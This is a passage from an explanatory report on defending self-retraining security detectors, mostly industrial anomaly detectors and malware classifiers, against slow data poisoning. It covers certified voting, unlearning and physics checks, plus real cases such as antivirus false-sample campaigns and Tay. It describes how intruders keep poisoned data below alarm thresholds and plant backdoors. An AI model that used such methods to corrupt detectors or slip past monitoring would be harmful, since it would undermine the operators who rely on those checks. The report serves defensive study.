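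### Tracing an error back to its source

Sometimes the first sign of poisoning is an attack that the model failed to detect. Engineers then want to know which training data caused the model to accept it. In principle, they can remove a record, retrain the model and see whether it detects the attack. Because retraining once for every record would take too long, practical methods estimate the effect of removing a record or remove records in groups.

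Tracing slow poisoning requires removing readings in groups. Removing any single reading from an averaging detector hardly changes the average, so no single record explains the mistake, even if hundreds together do. Removing all the readings one gauge has supplied since March, for example, could reveal the cause, if the archive records each reading's source and time.

Retraining can also remove early evidence of an attack. By the time the attack succeeds, the earliest false readings, which prepared the detector to accept the later ones, may have dropped out of the training window. An operator who traces the error through the current training set will then find only the latest false readings and date the intrusion too late. To look further back, the operator needs the earlier versions of the model and the data used to train each one.

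Tracing should work better when a few records cause most of the damage, as in the tests by Kravchik and colleagues, where a single corrupted sample was often enough. The slow-poisoning experiments on networks and plants did not measure how well tracing works, so its value against gradual corruption is still an inference. Tracing also needs a confirmed mistake to start from, so it is more useful for investigating an incident than for early warning.

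### Checking readings against physics

Water cannot appear in a tank without flowing in, and this gives the defender a reference that no training data can alter. The level after one time step should be

next level = current level + (inflow − outflow) / area of the tank's base.

If 2 litres a second flow into a tank with a base of 2 square metres, and nothing flows out, the level should rise by 60 centimetres in ten minutes. If the gauge shows a rise of only 30 centimetres, the gauge or the flow reading is wrong, or the tank is leaking. The check does not identify the cause, but any of these is reason to inspect the tank.

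Urbina, Giraldo and colleagues (2016), in *Limiting the Impact of Stealthy Attacks on Industrial Control Systems*, tested this equation in a small six-stage water-treatment plant. They compared an alarm on single readings with an alarm on the cumulative sum of the differences between predicted and reported levels. They assumed an intruder who knew the alarm rule and always stayed below its threshold, which made the detection rate zero by definition. So they measured how much harm the intruder could do without raising an alarm, and how often each rule raised false alarms. An operator comparing defences against slow poisoning can also use these measures, because a high detection rate against clumsy attacks can be misleading.

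To make the tank overflow, the intruder had to hide 30 centimetres of water. The single-reading rule could prevent this only with a threshold so low that it caused many false alarms. The cumulative rule prevented it while raising a false alarm about every 170 minutes. Urbina and colleagues consider that rate tolerable, but it means almost 60 false alarms a week from a single tank. They also measured it over only eight hours of normal operation, long enough for about three such alarms.

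The acidity of the water was harder to protect because no simple equation described it. The team had to train three models on the plant's records. The best one delayed dangerous acidity for more than five minutes, and the other two for less than three. Given enough time, an intruder could defeat all of them. A model learned from plant records also lacks the main advantage of a physical law, because poisoned records could corrupt it along with the detector.

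These tests involved false live readings, but the same equation can screen training data. An operator can apply it to a whole archive and look for periods in which the recorded levels and flows disagree. The check needs trustworthy flow readings or valve positions, and it fails if the intruder can falsify those to match the level. Adding a gauge of a different type on a separate network makes such falsification harder. Physical checks cannot screen data that no physical law governs, such as spam or office network traffic.

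### Drift detectors that resist poisoning

Some drift detectors also learn from data. Yang and colleagues showed that attacks can affect a malware classifier and its drift detector together. In 2020, Korycki and Krawczyk had already designed a drift detector that limits how much suspicious records influence its training.

The detector uses a small neural network that learns a compressed description of the data stream and rebuilds each new batch of 25 to 100 records from it. A statistical test then checks whether the trend in the rebuilding error for one batch helps to predict the trend in the next. If it doesn't, the detector reports drift. During training, the network gives less weight to extreme records and ignores inputs that look like noise.

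Korycki and Krawczyk compared the new detector with five standard drift detectors on 12 data streams of between one million and nearly ten million records, including recordings of network intrusions. In one set of tests, they randomly changed the labels of 5 to 25% of the records. In another, they inserted up to 100 groups of 250 false records, each group resembling a consistent new pattern. The new detector ranked first on every stream in both sets of tests, and again when only 5 to 30% of the records had labels. With many false groups in the stream, classifiers that relied on the standard detectors did worse than random guessing.

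The ranking is more reliable than the size of the advantage. The published formula for the main score measures lost performance, but the paper reports higher scores as better. Separate accuracy curves support the ranking.

Reducing the weight of extreme records mattered more against changed labels, and ignoring noisy inputs mattered more against the false groups. Neither safeguard is well suited to slow poisoning, in which the false records are neither extreme nor noisy. The detector also compares neighbouring batches, so it shares the weakness of the weekly check. Instead of a trusted dataset, it relies on the assumption that attacks come at intervals and make up a small part of the stream. The false groups, for instance, never exceeded about 2.5% of a stream. An intruder who continuously falsifies one gauge breaks that assumption, because every reading from the gauge is false.

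### When the reference goes out of date

The main objection to a fixed reference is that it becomes outdated. A plant can change so much that an old detector becomes useless, as happened on the testbed that Kravchik and colleagues mention. An operator who kept such a reference would get constant alarms and soon ignore them.

However, the reference does not have to change as often as the working model. A plant can retrain its detector every week and replace the reference only on a fixed schedule or after a known change, such as a new pump. Malware experiments by Berruz Chungata and colleagues offer some support for this, because waiting for a detected change before retraining reduced accuracy only slightly. But the process was fully automatic and nobody poisoned the data, so the results do not show whether human reviewers would recognise poison when approving a new reference.

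*Dual Adaptive Windows toward Concept-Drift in Online Network Intrusion Detection* (Hu, Ma and colleagues, 2025) describes an intrusion detector that compares short-term and long-term averages of its own errors. When the comparison indicates drift, the detector replaces its classifier with one trained on recent traffic. It needs the true label of each connection to calculate its errors, and independent labels would give it some protection. Without them, an adversary who triggered a replacement could also supply the data used to train it.

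A reviewer can check whether the maintenance log records a change on the date the readings began to move, whether that change would explain the direction and size of the movement, and whether a separate gauge shows the same movement. An automatic system usually can't make these checks. They work best for abrupt changes. Wear is gradual and leaves no date in the log, so an intruder who imitates a worn pump will be harder to catch, at least until someone inspects the pump.

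Renewing the reference can also bring back the problem it was meant to solve. If reviewers renew it every ten retrainings, the intruder's shift reaches only 0.5 standard deviations each time and never triggers the one-deviation limit, yet after 100 retrainings the model has moved by five standard deviations. To prevent this, an operator can keep every retired reference, compare each proposed one with all of them, and ask for an explanation of the total shift as well as the latest step. If a new pump accounted for two of the five standard deviations, someone would still have to inspect the tank to find out what caused the other three.

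## Which defences limit the damage, and what do they cost?

If an intruder imitates a worn pump well enough, reviewers may attribute the false readings to wear and let them into the training data. Some defences still limit the harm by restricting how much any one source, record or month of data can change the model. Most also make the model less accurate or slower to adapt to real changes.

### Controlling what enters the training data

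A sensor can authenticate its readings by attaching a short code computed from the reading, the time and a secret key. The historian repeats the calculation and rejects the reading if the codes differ, so an intruder on the network cannot alter a reading on its way or replay an old one. Authentication does not help if the intruder controls the sensor itself or, as Yu and colleagues warn, interferes with its physical surroundings.

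Digital signatures protect stored records in a similar way. If the plant signs each day's records and keeps the signing key on another machine, an intruder who later edits a file in the historian cannot produce a valid signature for it. A signature shows only that a record has not changed since the plant signed it, so signatures would expose tampering with the archive but not the falsified level gauge, whose readings were already false when they were signed. The program that trains the model should also have read-only access to the archive.

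Storing each training record's source and time of arrival also helps. An operator who discovers a falsified gauge needs this information to tell which records came from it, although storing it does not keep poisoned data out.

When many outsiders supply data, the operator can limit each sender's share. With the averaging detector, a 5% limit would keep the expected shift to about 0.05 radii, however long the poisoning lasted. But the limit works only if the operator can tell senders apart, and one attacker can pose as many users, as Wang and Feizi (2023) point out in *Temporal Robustness against Data Poisoning*. The operator must also measure each sender's influence correctly, because the hostile emails in Nelson's spam tests were few but very long. A plant can seldom use such a limit, because a single gauge often supplies every reading of a tank's level.

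Delaying training on new data gives the operator time to discover an intruder before the model learns from the intruder's data. If a plant holds new data for 30 days and discards it on finding an intruder, the false data stays out of training as long as the plant discovers the intrusion within that time. Respondents to the SANS survey usually discovered intrusions within a month. The drawback is that the model's training data is always at least 30 days old, so the model doesn't reflect more recent changes to the plant.

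### Training that tolerates bad records

Robust training reduces the influence of unusual records. The simplest example is using the median, the middle value when the readings are in order, instead of the mean. The table shows both for five tank-level readings in centimetres.

| Readings | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| All correct: 198, 199, 200, 201, 202 | 200 | 200 |
| One far too low: 198, 199, 200, 201, 102 | 180 | 199 |
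| Two slightly low: 198, 199, 200, 197, 197 | 198.2 | 198 |
| All two centimetres low: 196, 197, 198, 199, 200 | 198 | 198 |

Robust statistics such as the median work best against large errors in a minority of records, but slow poisoning often consists of small errors in all of them. One wildly wrong gauge reading can move the mean by 20 centimetres and the median by only 1 centimetre. Two slightly false readings, however, can move the median at least as much as the mean, and if the gauge shifts every reading, both move by that amount. ANTIDOTE, which relied on medians, did best when the extra traffic grew quickly enough to look abnormal.

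Another defence is to filter the incoming data. In a 2019 paper, Wang and colleagues compared filters for simple linear classifiers trained on tumour records, two sets of images and film reviews, with an adversary who supplied 10% of the stream. Error was usually lowest when the filter let through 70% or 90% of the clean records, because tighter filters discarded so much clean data that learning slowed.

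They also proved that the damage the same 10% can do depends on how much information each clean record contains. If every clean record contains all the information the classifier needs, the adversary can cause errors on at most 10% of the clean records. In a task with 10,000 features, where each clean record contains information about only one feature, the adversary can almost certainly cause errors on at least half of the first million clean records. Both proofs assume a weak filter that limits only the size of each record. Even so, the results suggest that a malware classifier with many rare features needs more protection than a detector with a few repetitive signals.

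The 2019 study did not guarantee an overall limit on the damage, but *Keeping up with dynamic attackers* calculates one for an adversary who watches every update and adapts. Designers can use this limit to weigh worst-case damage against accuracy on clean data when they choose the model's settings, such as how far each record may move the model. The paper tested linear classifiers on pairs of image classes and on ratings of chatbot answers. In the image tests, with 1 to 5% of records corrupted, every attack did less damage than the calculated limit.

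The guarantee applies only to averages and linear classifiers, and the paper leaves neural networks to future work. It also assumes that each record has the same fixed chance of being poisoned. This assumption reasonably describes hostile users among many honest ones, but not a gauge that always gives false readings.

### Letting separate models vote

A certified defence comes with a proof that no adversary within a stated limit can change a particular decision. In *Deep Partition Aggregation*, Levine and Feizi (2020) get such a proof by dividing the training data into separate parts, training one model on each part and letting the models vote. A fixed calculation on each record's content determines its part, so adding or removing one record affects only one model and can change only one vote.

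Suppose 51 models classify a file, 33 as hostile and 18 as harmless. Each vote that changes sides reduces the lead of 15 by two. After seven changes the vote is 26 to 25 and the file is still classified as hostile, but an eighth could reverse the decision. The certificate for this file therefore covers up to seven added or removed records. Altering a record counts as two changes, because the altered version may go to a different model, so the certificate covers only three alterations.

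With more models, the vote can in principle tolerate more changes, but each model has less data to learn from. The table shows this trade-off on three image collections. For at least half of the test images, the answer was correct and could not be changed by the number of additions or removals in the fourth column. Training time is the total for all the models on one graphics processor.

| Training images | Models | Accuracy on clean data | Changes tolerated | Training time |
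|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60,000 handwritten digits | 1,200 | 95.9% | 448 | 6.6 hours |
| 60,000 handwritten digits | 3,000 | 93.4% | 509 | 13.5 hours |
| 39,209 traffic signs | 50 | 89.2% | 20 | 2.2 hours |
| 39,209 traffic signs | 100 | 55.9% | 4 | 2.7 hours |
| 50,000 animals and vehicles | 50 | 70.2% | 9 | 1.2 hours |
| 50,000 animals and vehicles | 250 | 55.7% | 5 | 2.4 hours |

A model can learn the digits from a few dozen examples, but it needs more to learn the animals and vehicles. With 250 models, each one alone classified only 35% of those images correctly. An ordinary network trained on all the images usually gets more than 90% right, so the operator would give up at least 20 percentage points of accuracy to withstand nine changes among 50,000 images. In a plant that logs its sensors every second, nine added records amount to nine seconds of data.

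The method would also work for anomaly detectors that vote on whether to raise an alarm, but the usual retraining loop would undermine its guarantee. If the operator uses the current detectors to filter new records, a few poisoned records can change which honest records enter later training sets. The adversary then affects more votes than the poisoned records could alone. To keep the guarantee, the operator would have to filter new data with a fixed rule.

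Voting can protect against backdoors too. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) notes that this assumes the adversary's pattern would not fool unpoisoned models. The malware classifiers that Yang and colleagues tested often did not meet this condition. *Run-Off Election* (2023) improves the guarantee by holding a second vote between the two leading answers, but this adds nothing when a detector has only two answers, hostile and harmless.

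### Newer guarantees and their limits

Levine and Feizi assume the worst case, in which a single altered record is enough to change a model's vote. In *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning*, Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026) calculate how many changed labels each model can withstand. Suppose three models vote two to one that a file is hostile. Levine and Feizi's method cannot guarantee that result, because one change could reverse it. If each of the two majority models would need at least 40 changed labels to change its vote, the result can withstand 39.

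On the collection of animals and vehicles, this calculation let 10 models withstand up to 26.5% more label changes, at the median, than 1,000 models with the older guarantee. Training 10 models also takes far less computation. However, the exact calculation applies to an idealised, infinitely wide network and assumes the adversary can change only labels, so it is more relevant to malware classifiers than to plant detectors, which usually have no labels.

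Rose and Oprea (2026), in *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences*, account for limits on both how many records the adversary changes and how much it changes each one. They train each model on a small random sample of the data with random noise added, then combine the models' answers. Each sample leaves out most of the poisoned records, and the noise masks small changes in those that remain.

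In a backdoor test on handwritten ones and sevens, the method guaranteed a correct answer for more than 45% of test images when 2% of the training data was poisoned. An earlier method that added noise without sampling guaranteed none when 0.5% was poisoned. Rose and Oprea had to train 10,000 models for the digits and 1,000 for the harder pictures. Limiting the size of each alteration improved the guarantee, but this benefit disappeared quickly as the limit rose. In principle, their mathematics also covers tiny changes to every record, which would suit slow poisoning, but the strongest result they discuss covers poison in 3.5% of the records.

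Voting may protect better in practice than the proofs can guarantee. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) altered 10% of the examples that teach a small language model which answers people prefer. A known attack succeeded between 9% and 47% of the time against a single model, but at most 3% of the time against 20 models that voted on each word or word fragment. The operator has to run all 20 models for each answer. The result is also weak evidence of protection against an adversary who designs the poison to defeat the vote.

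Some data is hard to divide among separate models. *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026) studies models that learn from links between items, as a network monitor might learn from which machines communicate. If the adversary can alter both links and labels, the data supports only about 10 separate models, so their vote can tolerate only a few changes.

### Voting across time

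All these guarantees hold only up to a certain number or share of altered records, and slow poisoning can exceed that limit. A gauge that reports a false level every second for six months produces more than 15 million false records. Wang and Feizi therefore measure an attack by its timing. Its *earliness* is the time from the first poisoned record to the end of data collection, and its *duration* is the time from the first poisoned record to the last. If an attack runs from the start of January to the end of March and data collection ends at the end of December, its earliness is 12 months and its duration is three.

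In the simplest version of their defence, Wang and Feizi train one model on each month's data and let the latest models vote. Suppose 24 monthly detectors vote on whether to raise an alarm, and an intruder arrived no more than eight months ago. However many false records the intruder adds, they can corrupt only the eight newest models, so the other 16 are clean. If 13 of those 16 vote for an alarm, it goes off by 13 to 11 even if all eight newer models vote against it. If only 11 do, the intruder could suppress the alarm by 13 to 11.

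The guarantee holds only if the intruder cannot insert a record dated before the attack began. It still holds if the intruder chooses when to send a false record, or blocks a genuine one and resends it later. A plant can meet this condition by recording when each reading first arrived and preventing later edits. It should also protect the old models, because an intruder who can replace them controls their votes.

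Wang and Feizi tested the method by sorting 191,939 news headlines from 2012 to 2017 into 41 categories. The best ordinary model, trained on the latest month, got 54.09% right. Voting by 24 monthly models was only slightly less accurate, and it guaranteed a sizeable share of the answers against attacks that had begun up to 8 to 11 months earlier or lasted up to 6 to 9 months. Training takes almost no extra computing, since the operator trains one new model a month anyway and keeps the old ones. Answering takes more computing, but only a little more if the models share most of their network, as they did here.

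Although the average cost is low, the vote adapts slowly when the plant changes. If a plant replaces a pump, models trained before the replacement will treat the new water level as abnormal. With 24 monthly models, false alarms could continue for about a year, until models trained since the replacement form a majority. After a documented change, the operator can retire the old models, but the few that remain provide only a weak guarantee until more accumulate. An intruder who stays for more than half of the voting period can also win the vote, because most of the models will have been trained during the intrusion.

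If a plant uses its current model to filter new data for retraining, false readings from March can influence which records it keeps in June, after the intruder has left. This breaks the guarantee based on duration, which depends on the damage ending with the attack. The guarantee based on earliness still holds, because every affected model dates from after the attack began.

The same calculation can help investigators, because it also works on data that may already be poisoned. If a missed alarm has a certificate of eight months, poisoning that began within the last eight months cannot have caused it, so investigators should look for an earlier intrusion or another cause.

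*Keeping up with dynamic attackers* objects that Wang and Feizi's adversary poisons stored datasets all at once and does not react to the model. The objection is weaker for the vote, because the proof covers every possible set of false records within the time limit, including those an adaptive adversary would choose. It is stronger where the model's decisions change later clean data, either by filtering it or by affecting the plant. Rose and Oprea returned to counting altered records in 2026, as did Mohgaonkar and colleagues. All the voting methods described here were tested on images, text or linked data, so their drawbacks for a working plant detector are still unknown.

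### Releasing a new version gradually

An operator can run a new version of the model beside the old one for a few weeks and compare their alarms before letting the new one act. This should expose a version that raises many false alarms. The parallel run also has to include the reference model to expose slow poisoning.

A company that scans files on millions of phones can release a new version to 1% of them first, then to more if nothing goes wrong. A single plant can't do this, but it can increase the model's authority in stages. A new detector might only advise operators for its first month and be allowed to block connections later. Staging limits the harm from obvious mistakes, but a backdoor could stay hidden through every stage if nothing triggers it.

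Permanently running an old and a new version of the detector, with an alarm if either detects an anomaly, offers more protection. Kravchik and colleagues tested a similar pairing, but their detectors differed in design rather than age. However, the older version would raise more and more false alarms as the plant changed.

### Restoring a clean model

Suppose a plant retrains its model weekly and discovers in week 30 that a gauge has been giving false readings since week 10. The operator needs to restore the model from week 9, with its threshold and settings, because last week's model would help very little. The operator then has to retrain the older model to make up for 21 weeks of change. If the plant keeps only the latest 12 weeks of data, it has already deleted the last clean readings from that gauge. Keeping old models and their training data for at least as long as an intruder might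 stay hidden is therefore part of the defence.

The date the poisoning began will often be uncertain. An operator who guesses too late restores a model that is still poisoned, and one who guesses too early discards useful data. The plant can have a person check the restored model's alarms at first, and retrain the model on records from gauges the intruder did not control. For data-driven controllers, Secure DeePC can sometimes rebuild the false records from protected ones.

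Time-based voting makes recovery easier because the operator can remove the models trained since the intrusion and keep using the older ones while training new ones on clean data. Under Levine and Feizi's method, removing a known bad record requires retraining only the model that used it.

### Removing the influence of chosen records

Retraining a large model from scratch can be very expensive, so researchers have looked for ways to adjust a trained model so that it behaves as if certain records had never been in its training data. They developed this approach, called machine unlearning, mainly to delete personal data, where the operator knows exactly which records to remove.

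Unlearning does not reliably undo poisoning, even when the poisoned records are known. In *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2024) gave eight leading methods every poisoned record and a fairly large computing budget. No method could undo all the types of poisoning they tested on image classifiers and language models. One test added faint random noise to some training examples, with little effect on accuracy, and then checked the model for traces of that noise. A method can therefore restore normal accuracy and still leave some of the poison's influence in the model. *MUBox* (2025), a benchmark in which the model's owner knows the poisoned records, also found that success varied greatly with the type of attack.

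The operator usually finds only some of the poisoned data. In *Corrective Machine Unlearning* (2024), Goel, Prabhu and colleagues manipulated 1% of a set of training images, then removed 80% of the manipulated images and retrained from scratch. The manipulated images that remained, 0.2% of the training data, were enough to sustain the harmful effects. Similarly, *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* (2026) reports that existing removal methods deteriorate rapidly when the operator has identified less than 80% of the bad data.

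Selective Synaptic Dampening did better with partial knowledge of which records were poisoned. It weakens the parameters that matter most to the known bad records, and it removed a backdoor when Goel and colleagues identified only 10% of the poisoned images. But it noticeably reduced accuracy, and it failed completely when the manipulation swapped labels between two classes. Schoepf and Foster (2024) refined the method in *Potion* and cut the average loss of accuracy from 5.68% to 1.41%.

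*Subtract the Corruption* (2025) compares Potion with a new method that does not need the original training data. Before removal, the backdoor worked every time.

| Images and share poisoned | Accuracy before | Accuracy, new method | Backdoor success, new method | Accuracy, Potion | Backdoor success, Potion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 classes, 2% | 95.8% | 90.8% | 2.1% | 95.3% | 2.3% |
| 10 classes, 10% | 95.6% | 77.7% | 2.2% | 18.2% | 1.0% |
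| 10 classes, 20% | 95.2% | 88.2% | 2.0% | 12.3% | 83.3% |
| 100 classes, 2% | 82.5% | 79.5% | 2.3% | 82.0% | 0.8% |
| 100 classes, 10% | 81.4% | 73.0% | 1.3% | 79.4% | 2.4% |
| 100 classes, 20% | 80.4% | 68.3% | 1.7% | 73.0% | 0.6% |

Potion kept more accuracy than the new method in four of the six cases but ruined the model in the other two. The new method removed most of the backdoor every time but lowered accuracy by 3 to 18 percentage points. A security team could not safely redeploy a model repaired by either method without retesting it.

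It may be safer to use the known damage to find more of the poison and then retrain. *Using Influence Functions to Unlearn Poisons* starts from an input that the model misjudges, changes it slightly, and looks for training records whose influence on the answer drops sharply. Clean records do not consistently show this drop. Retraining without the records it found undid three attacks on image classifiers. However, *Hard to Forget* (2021) found that an adversary can supply data that slows down some unlearning methods.

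These experiments used backdoors, wrong labels and similar manipulations, and none tested a model that had drifted over many rounds of retraining. Most plant detectors don't need unlearning. The sequence autoencoder that Ozbek and colleagues tested trained in under three minutes, so an operator who knows which gauge was false, and since when, can discard its readings from that period and retrain the model. Unlearning would be more useful for security tools built on large language models, which are too expensive to retrain.

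### Retraining less often

Retraining less often gives an adversary fewer chances to move the model. Each version also stays in use longer, so reviewers have more time to examine the next one. But this offers little protection when the adversary's target is as close to the threshold as the web attacks that Kloft and Laskov studied, because a single round of retraining could move the model far enough.

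The drawback of retraining less often depends on how quickly the data changes. It was small for the malware classifiers that Berruz Chungata and colleagues retrained only after detecting a change, but their study included no attacker. Nelson tested slow poisoning only with weekly retraining, so neither study shows which retraining interval is best under attack.

Wang and Feizi's results on headlines suggest that one retraining schedule may not suit a whole system. For world news, a model trained on the latest month got 59% right, compared with 26% for one trained on the latest twelve. For travel, the model trained on twelve months did better, with 62% compared with 52%. A plant could also have parts that change at different rates, such as a filter that clogs within weeks and a storage tank that behaves the same way for years. Its operators could retrain the filter's detector often, under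 closer review, and leave the tank's detector alone until someone changes the equipment.

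## Has it happened outside the laboratory?

Most of the evidence on poisoning comes from experiments in which researchers corrupted the data themselves. Reports from outside the laboratory are harder to judge, and they can confirm an attempt, an effect on the model, or a physical consequence. Investigators can confirm an attempt by showing that an adversary deliberately sent false data to a system that learns from it. To confirm an effect on the model, they must show that the false data changed its answers, ideally by comparing the model with a version trained without that data. To confirm a physical consequence, they must trace a change in a machine or process back to those answers.

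### Spam reports against Gmail

Gmail's spam filter learns partly from users, who can report that a message is not spam. Bursztein (2018) writes in *Attacks against machine learning*, an overview of Google's defences against abuse, that some of the most advanced spammer groups regularly exploit this by reporting huge numbers of spam messages as legitimate. He counts at least four large attempts between the end of November 2017 and early 2018.

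Bursztein gives a first-hand account of repeated attempts but does not say whether they ever changed the filter's classifications, and Google would have had little reason to publicise it if they had. The spammers also sent their reports in large bursts, unlike in slow poisoning. A company is much more likely to notice a burst than a gradual attempt, so the count is weak evidence of how many slower attempts there were.

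Bursztein recommends limiting how many training examples any one user or internet address can contribute, comparing each new classifier with the previous one, and releasing it only if it correctly classifies a fixed set of examples.

### False samples sent to antivirus companies

The best-documented harm took a single day. On 7 March 2013, Microsoft's antivirus software began to flag three harmless programs as malicious, including the installer for a Brother printer. In *Working together to defeat attacks against AV automation*, Jia and Batchelder (2013) report Microsoft's finding that someone had sent its automated systems hundreds of clean files the day before. The files contained fragments of the patterns that Microsoft and other companies used to recognise malware, and the systems then produced detections that matched genuine software. The mistakes affected hundreds of thousands of customers,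 and Microsoft corrected them within eight hours.

Other antivirus companies also found doctored files, so the attempt and the wrong detections are well established, even though a company might prefer to blame an attacker rather than its own software. It is less clear whether a learned model was at fault. Jia and Batchelder refer only to "automated systems", which may have extracted patterns by fixed rules, like the worm filters that Chung and Mok studied.

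Two years later, the Reuters article *Russian antivirus firm faked malware to harm rivals* (Menn, 2015) reported an allegation that Kaspersky Lab, an antivirus company based in Moscow, was behind some attacks of this kind. Two anonymous former employees said the company had secretly tricked rivals' products into flagging harmless files, partly to punish companies that copied its work. Kaspersky Lab (2015) called the accusations "meritless and simply false" and said that an unknown source had caused it to make similar mistakes in 2012.

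The full text, reprinted as iTnews' *Kaspersky faked malware to harm rivals*, shows that Reuters had no evidence linking Kaspersky to the attack on Microsoft. It also reports that Avast found a large range of doctored network drivers. AVG's former chief technology officer said that bad samples arrived in waves, usually four times a year, for about four years until early 2013. He said they stopped after AVG installed special filters, though the senders may have stopped for their own reasons.

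The former Kaspersky employees alleged an even longer campaign, running off and on for more than ten years. Either period would be long enough for slow poisoning, but neither account suggests that later samples built on the effects of earlier ones, so the senders could have been repeating the same trick.

The senders' identity is still disputed. Boris Sharov, the head of Kaspersky's main Russian competitor, Dr.Web, told the security news site KrebsOnSecurity (2015) that he doubted Kaspersky had deliberately attacked its rivals. As a competitor, he had no obvious reason to protect Kaspersky, but he was not neutral either, because Dr.Web had run a similar test of other companies' products.

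People who train malware classifiers can learn more from the two companies' tests than from the argument over blame. In 2010, Kaspersky announced that it had created harmless files and reported them as malicious to VirusTotal, a service that collects antivirus verdicts. According to Reuters, there were ten files, and as many as 14 other companies had declared them dangerous within a week and a half. Kaspersky's statement mentions 20 files. Both counts could be right if Kaspersky marked only half of the files as malicious.

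Dr.Web sent slightly modified clean files to a testing laboratory and explained that they were harmless. Seven antivirus products flagged them anyway, and a week later half of the products flagged them. Sharov says Dr.Web itself never marked the files as malicious.

Antivirus programs' verdicts are therefore not always independent. Yudin and colleagues labelled an Android app malicious if at least four programs flagged it. This rule is sensible if the programs make mistakes independently, but it offers much less protection if a dozen companies copy one false verdict. Security executives told Reuters in 2015 that companies had become less willing to accept a competitor's verdict without checking it, so the problem may have shrunk since 2010.

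### The cases in MITRE ATLAS

The US non-profit MITRE still updates *ATLAS* (2020), its public catalogue of attacks on AI systems. The catalogue separates incidents from exercises, in which researchers attack a system to test it. In one incident, "VirusTotal Poisoning", the antivirus company McAfee noticed an unusual rise in reports of one ransomware family.

McAfee found that many samples had reached VirusTotal within a short time. They all had the same compile time, and their code was 74% to 98% similar. Someone had used a program to turn one ransomware file into many variants. Several antivirus companies began to classify these files as ransomware, although most of the variants would not run.

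MITRE states that the variants poisoned the data from which models learn to recognise this family, but its entry cites no published investigation, identifies no affected model and gives no measurement of accuracy before or after. The sender is unknown and may only have wanted to see which variants the antivirus products would catch. The companies' labels were also at least partly right, since every variant came from real ransomware. The entry is good evidence that someone flooded a shared source of training data with altered files, but weak evidence that this made a model worse.

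ATLAS also includes a case with a much clearer effect, though on a chatbot rather than a security model. In March 2016 Microsoft launched Tay, which learned from its conversations on Twitter. A coordinated group of users sent it abusive messages, and it began to send abuse to other people. Microsoft withdrew it within 24 hours. Some of the abuse came from a function that made Tay repeat whatever a user told it to, but according to MITRE, Tay later produced the same kind of language without prompting.

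Tay's failure was obvious within hours because its users could read what it had learned. A detector that has learned to accept an attack is harder to catch, because the only symptom is that it raises no alarm when the attack happens.

### A survey in which a quarter of organisations reported poisoning

One survey suggests that poisoning is far more common than these few cases imply. IO, which sells software for managing security and privacy compliance, reported that 26% of the organisations it surveyed had fallen victim to AI data poisoning in the past year. The research firm Censuswide questioned 3,001 people who work in information security for the survey, 2,000 in the UK and 1,001 in the US, according to ISMS.online's *The state of information security report 2025* (2025).

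That number is hard to accept as a count of confirmed cases. To answer correctly, a respondent would have to know that someone had deliberately altered a model's data. The experiments on drift show that this is difficult to establish even for researchers who planted the poison themselves. Some respondents may have counted failed attempts, accidental data errors, or false documents that a chatbot had retrieved. The survey also covered AI in general, so it gives no rate for attack detectors, let alone industrial ones.

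Fear may also have influenced the answers. Infosecurity Magazine's *A Quarter of UK and US Firms Suffer Data Poisoning Attacks* reports that the same security leaders were increasingly concerned about attempts to corrupt training data. A manager worried about poisoning is more likely to suspect it when a model fails for no clear reason, so the 26% is better read as the share who believe poisoning happened to them. IO also has a commercial interest in the result, because worried companies are more likely to buy compliance software.

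### Why there may be few cases in industrial plants

None of the incidents above involved an industrial plant. Dragos (2026), which sells monitoring for industrial networks, tracks 26 groups that threaten such networks. The summary of its latest annual report describes stolen data, destructive malware and ransomware in 2025, but no poisoned detector or controller. These sources therefore contain no confirmed case of slow poisoning in a plant. Other records may contain one, and a victim might never have published what it found.

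Slow poisoning of plants may be rare because few plants have a suitable model to poison. Neither the IO survey nor the Dragos summaries count plants that use self-updating models, but figures on monitoring give a rough upper limit for one type, detectors that learn from network traffic, because a plant must record its traffic to have one. Help Net Security's *OT teams are losing the time advantage against industrial threat actors* gives Dragos's estimate that fewer than 10% of industrial networks worldwide have monitoring. Dragos's *2026 OT Cybersecurity Year in Review* (2026) puts the share of networks with "visibility" at 30%, perhaps because it uses a looser definition or a different sample. Even at 30%, about 70% of industrial networks would have no learned traffic detector.

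This limit does not apply to learned controllers or to models that learn from the process itself, such as the detector in the water plant, which needs only the readings in the data historian. The number of plants that retrain either type automatically could be higher or lower than the monitoring figures suggest.

Intruders also have easier ways to cause harm. SANS Institute's *Top Takeaways from the Dragos 2026 OT Cybersecurity Report* notes that in many of the most disruptive incidents of 2025, attackers disabled the computers that operators use to see and manage the process, without directly manipulating controllers. Long outages followed. Avoiding detection can be easy too. According to Dragos' *Launched* (2026), a summary of the same report, testers misused legitimate tools without setting off an alert in 56% of penetration tests (authorised break-ins that test a company's defences).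 An intruder who can already go unnoticed gains little from spending months corrupting a detector.

### How long intruders stay

Time does not seem to be the main obstacle. Dragos puts the average stay of ransomware attackers in industrial networks at 42 days. That is long enough for six rounds of weekly retraining, but at most one round of quarterly retraining. In Nelson's simulations of a backbone network, three weekly rounds were enough to make the detector miss half of the floods.

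The comparison assumes that the intruder controls the right data from the first day, which is unlikely. Intruders need time to find the sensor or archive they want and to learn how the plant uses it. A few very long stays can also raise the average even if most stays are short. In the 2025 SANS survey, only about 17% of incidents took a month or more to detect, which suggests that most intruders have much less than 42 days. But the two sources cover different incidents and use different measures, so their figures can be compared only roughly.

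According to Dragos, organisations with comprehensive monitoring detected and contained ransomware in five days on average. Containment that fast would prevent most slow poisoning of a model retrained weekly, but not of one that updates after every record. Dragos presents this faster containment as proof that better detection leads to a better response. But Dragos sells such monitoring, and companies that invest in it probably also have larger security teams and better-separated networks, which would shorten an intruder's stay anyway.

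State-linked groups have more reason to poison a model slowly than ransomware gangs, which have to reveal themselves to collect a ransom. The SANS Institute writes that intruders often form their intentions months before they act. Dragos saw one group copy configuration files and alarm data from engineering workstations to find out what would make a process shut down. This is part of what the intruder in the chemical-plant simulation needed to know.

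Intruders have also reached the places where training data is kept. Help Net Security reports that ransomware disruption often came through servers that ran historian and engineering functions. Operators notice ransomware at once because it makes records unreadable, whereas poisoned records would be false but still readable. These incidents show that outsiders can reach the data, but not that anyone has altered it to mislead a model.

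### Whether operators would recognise it

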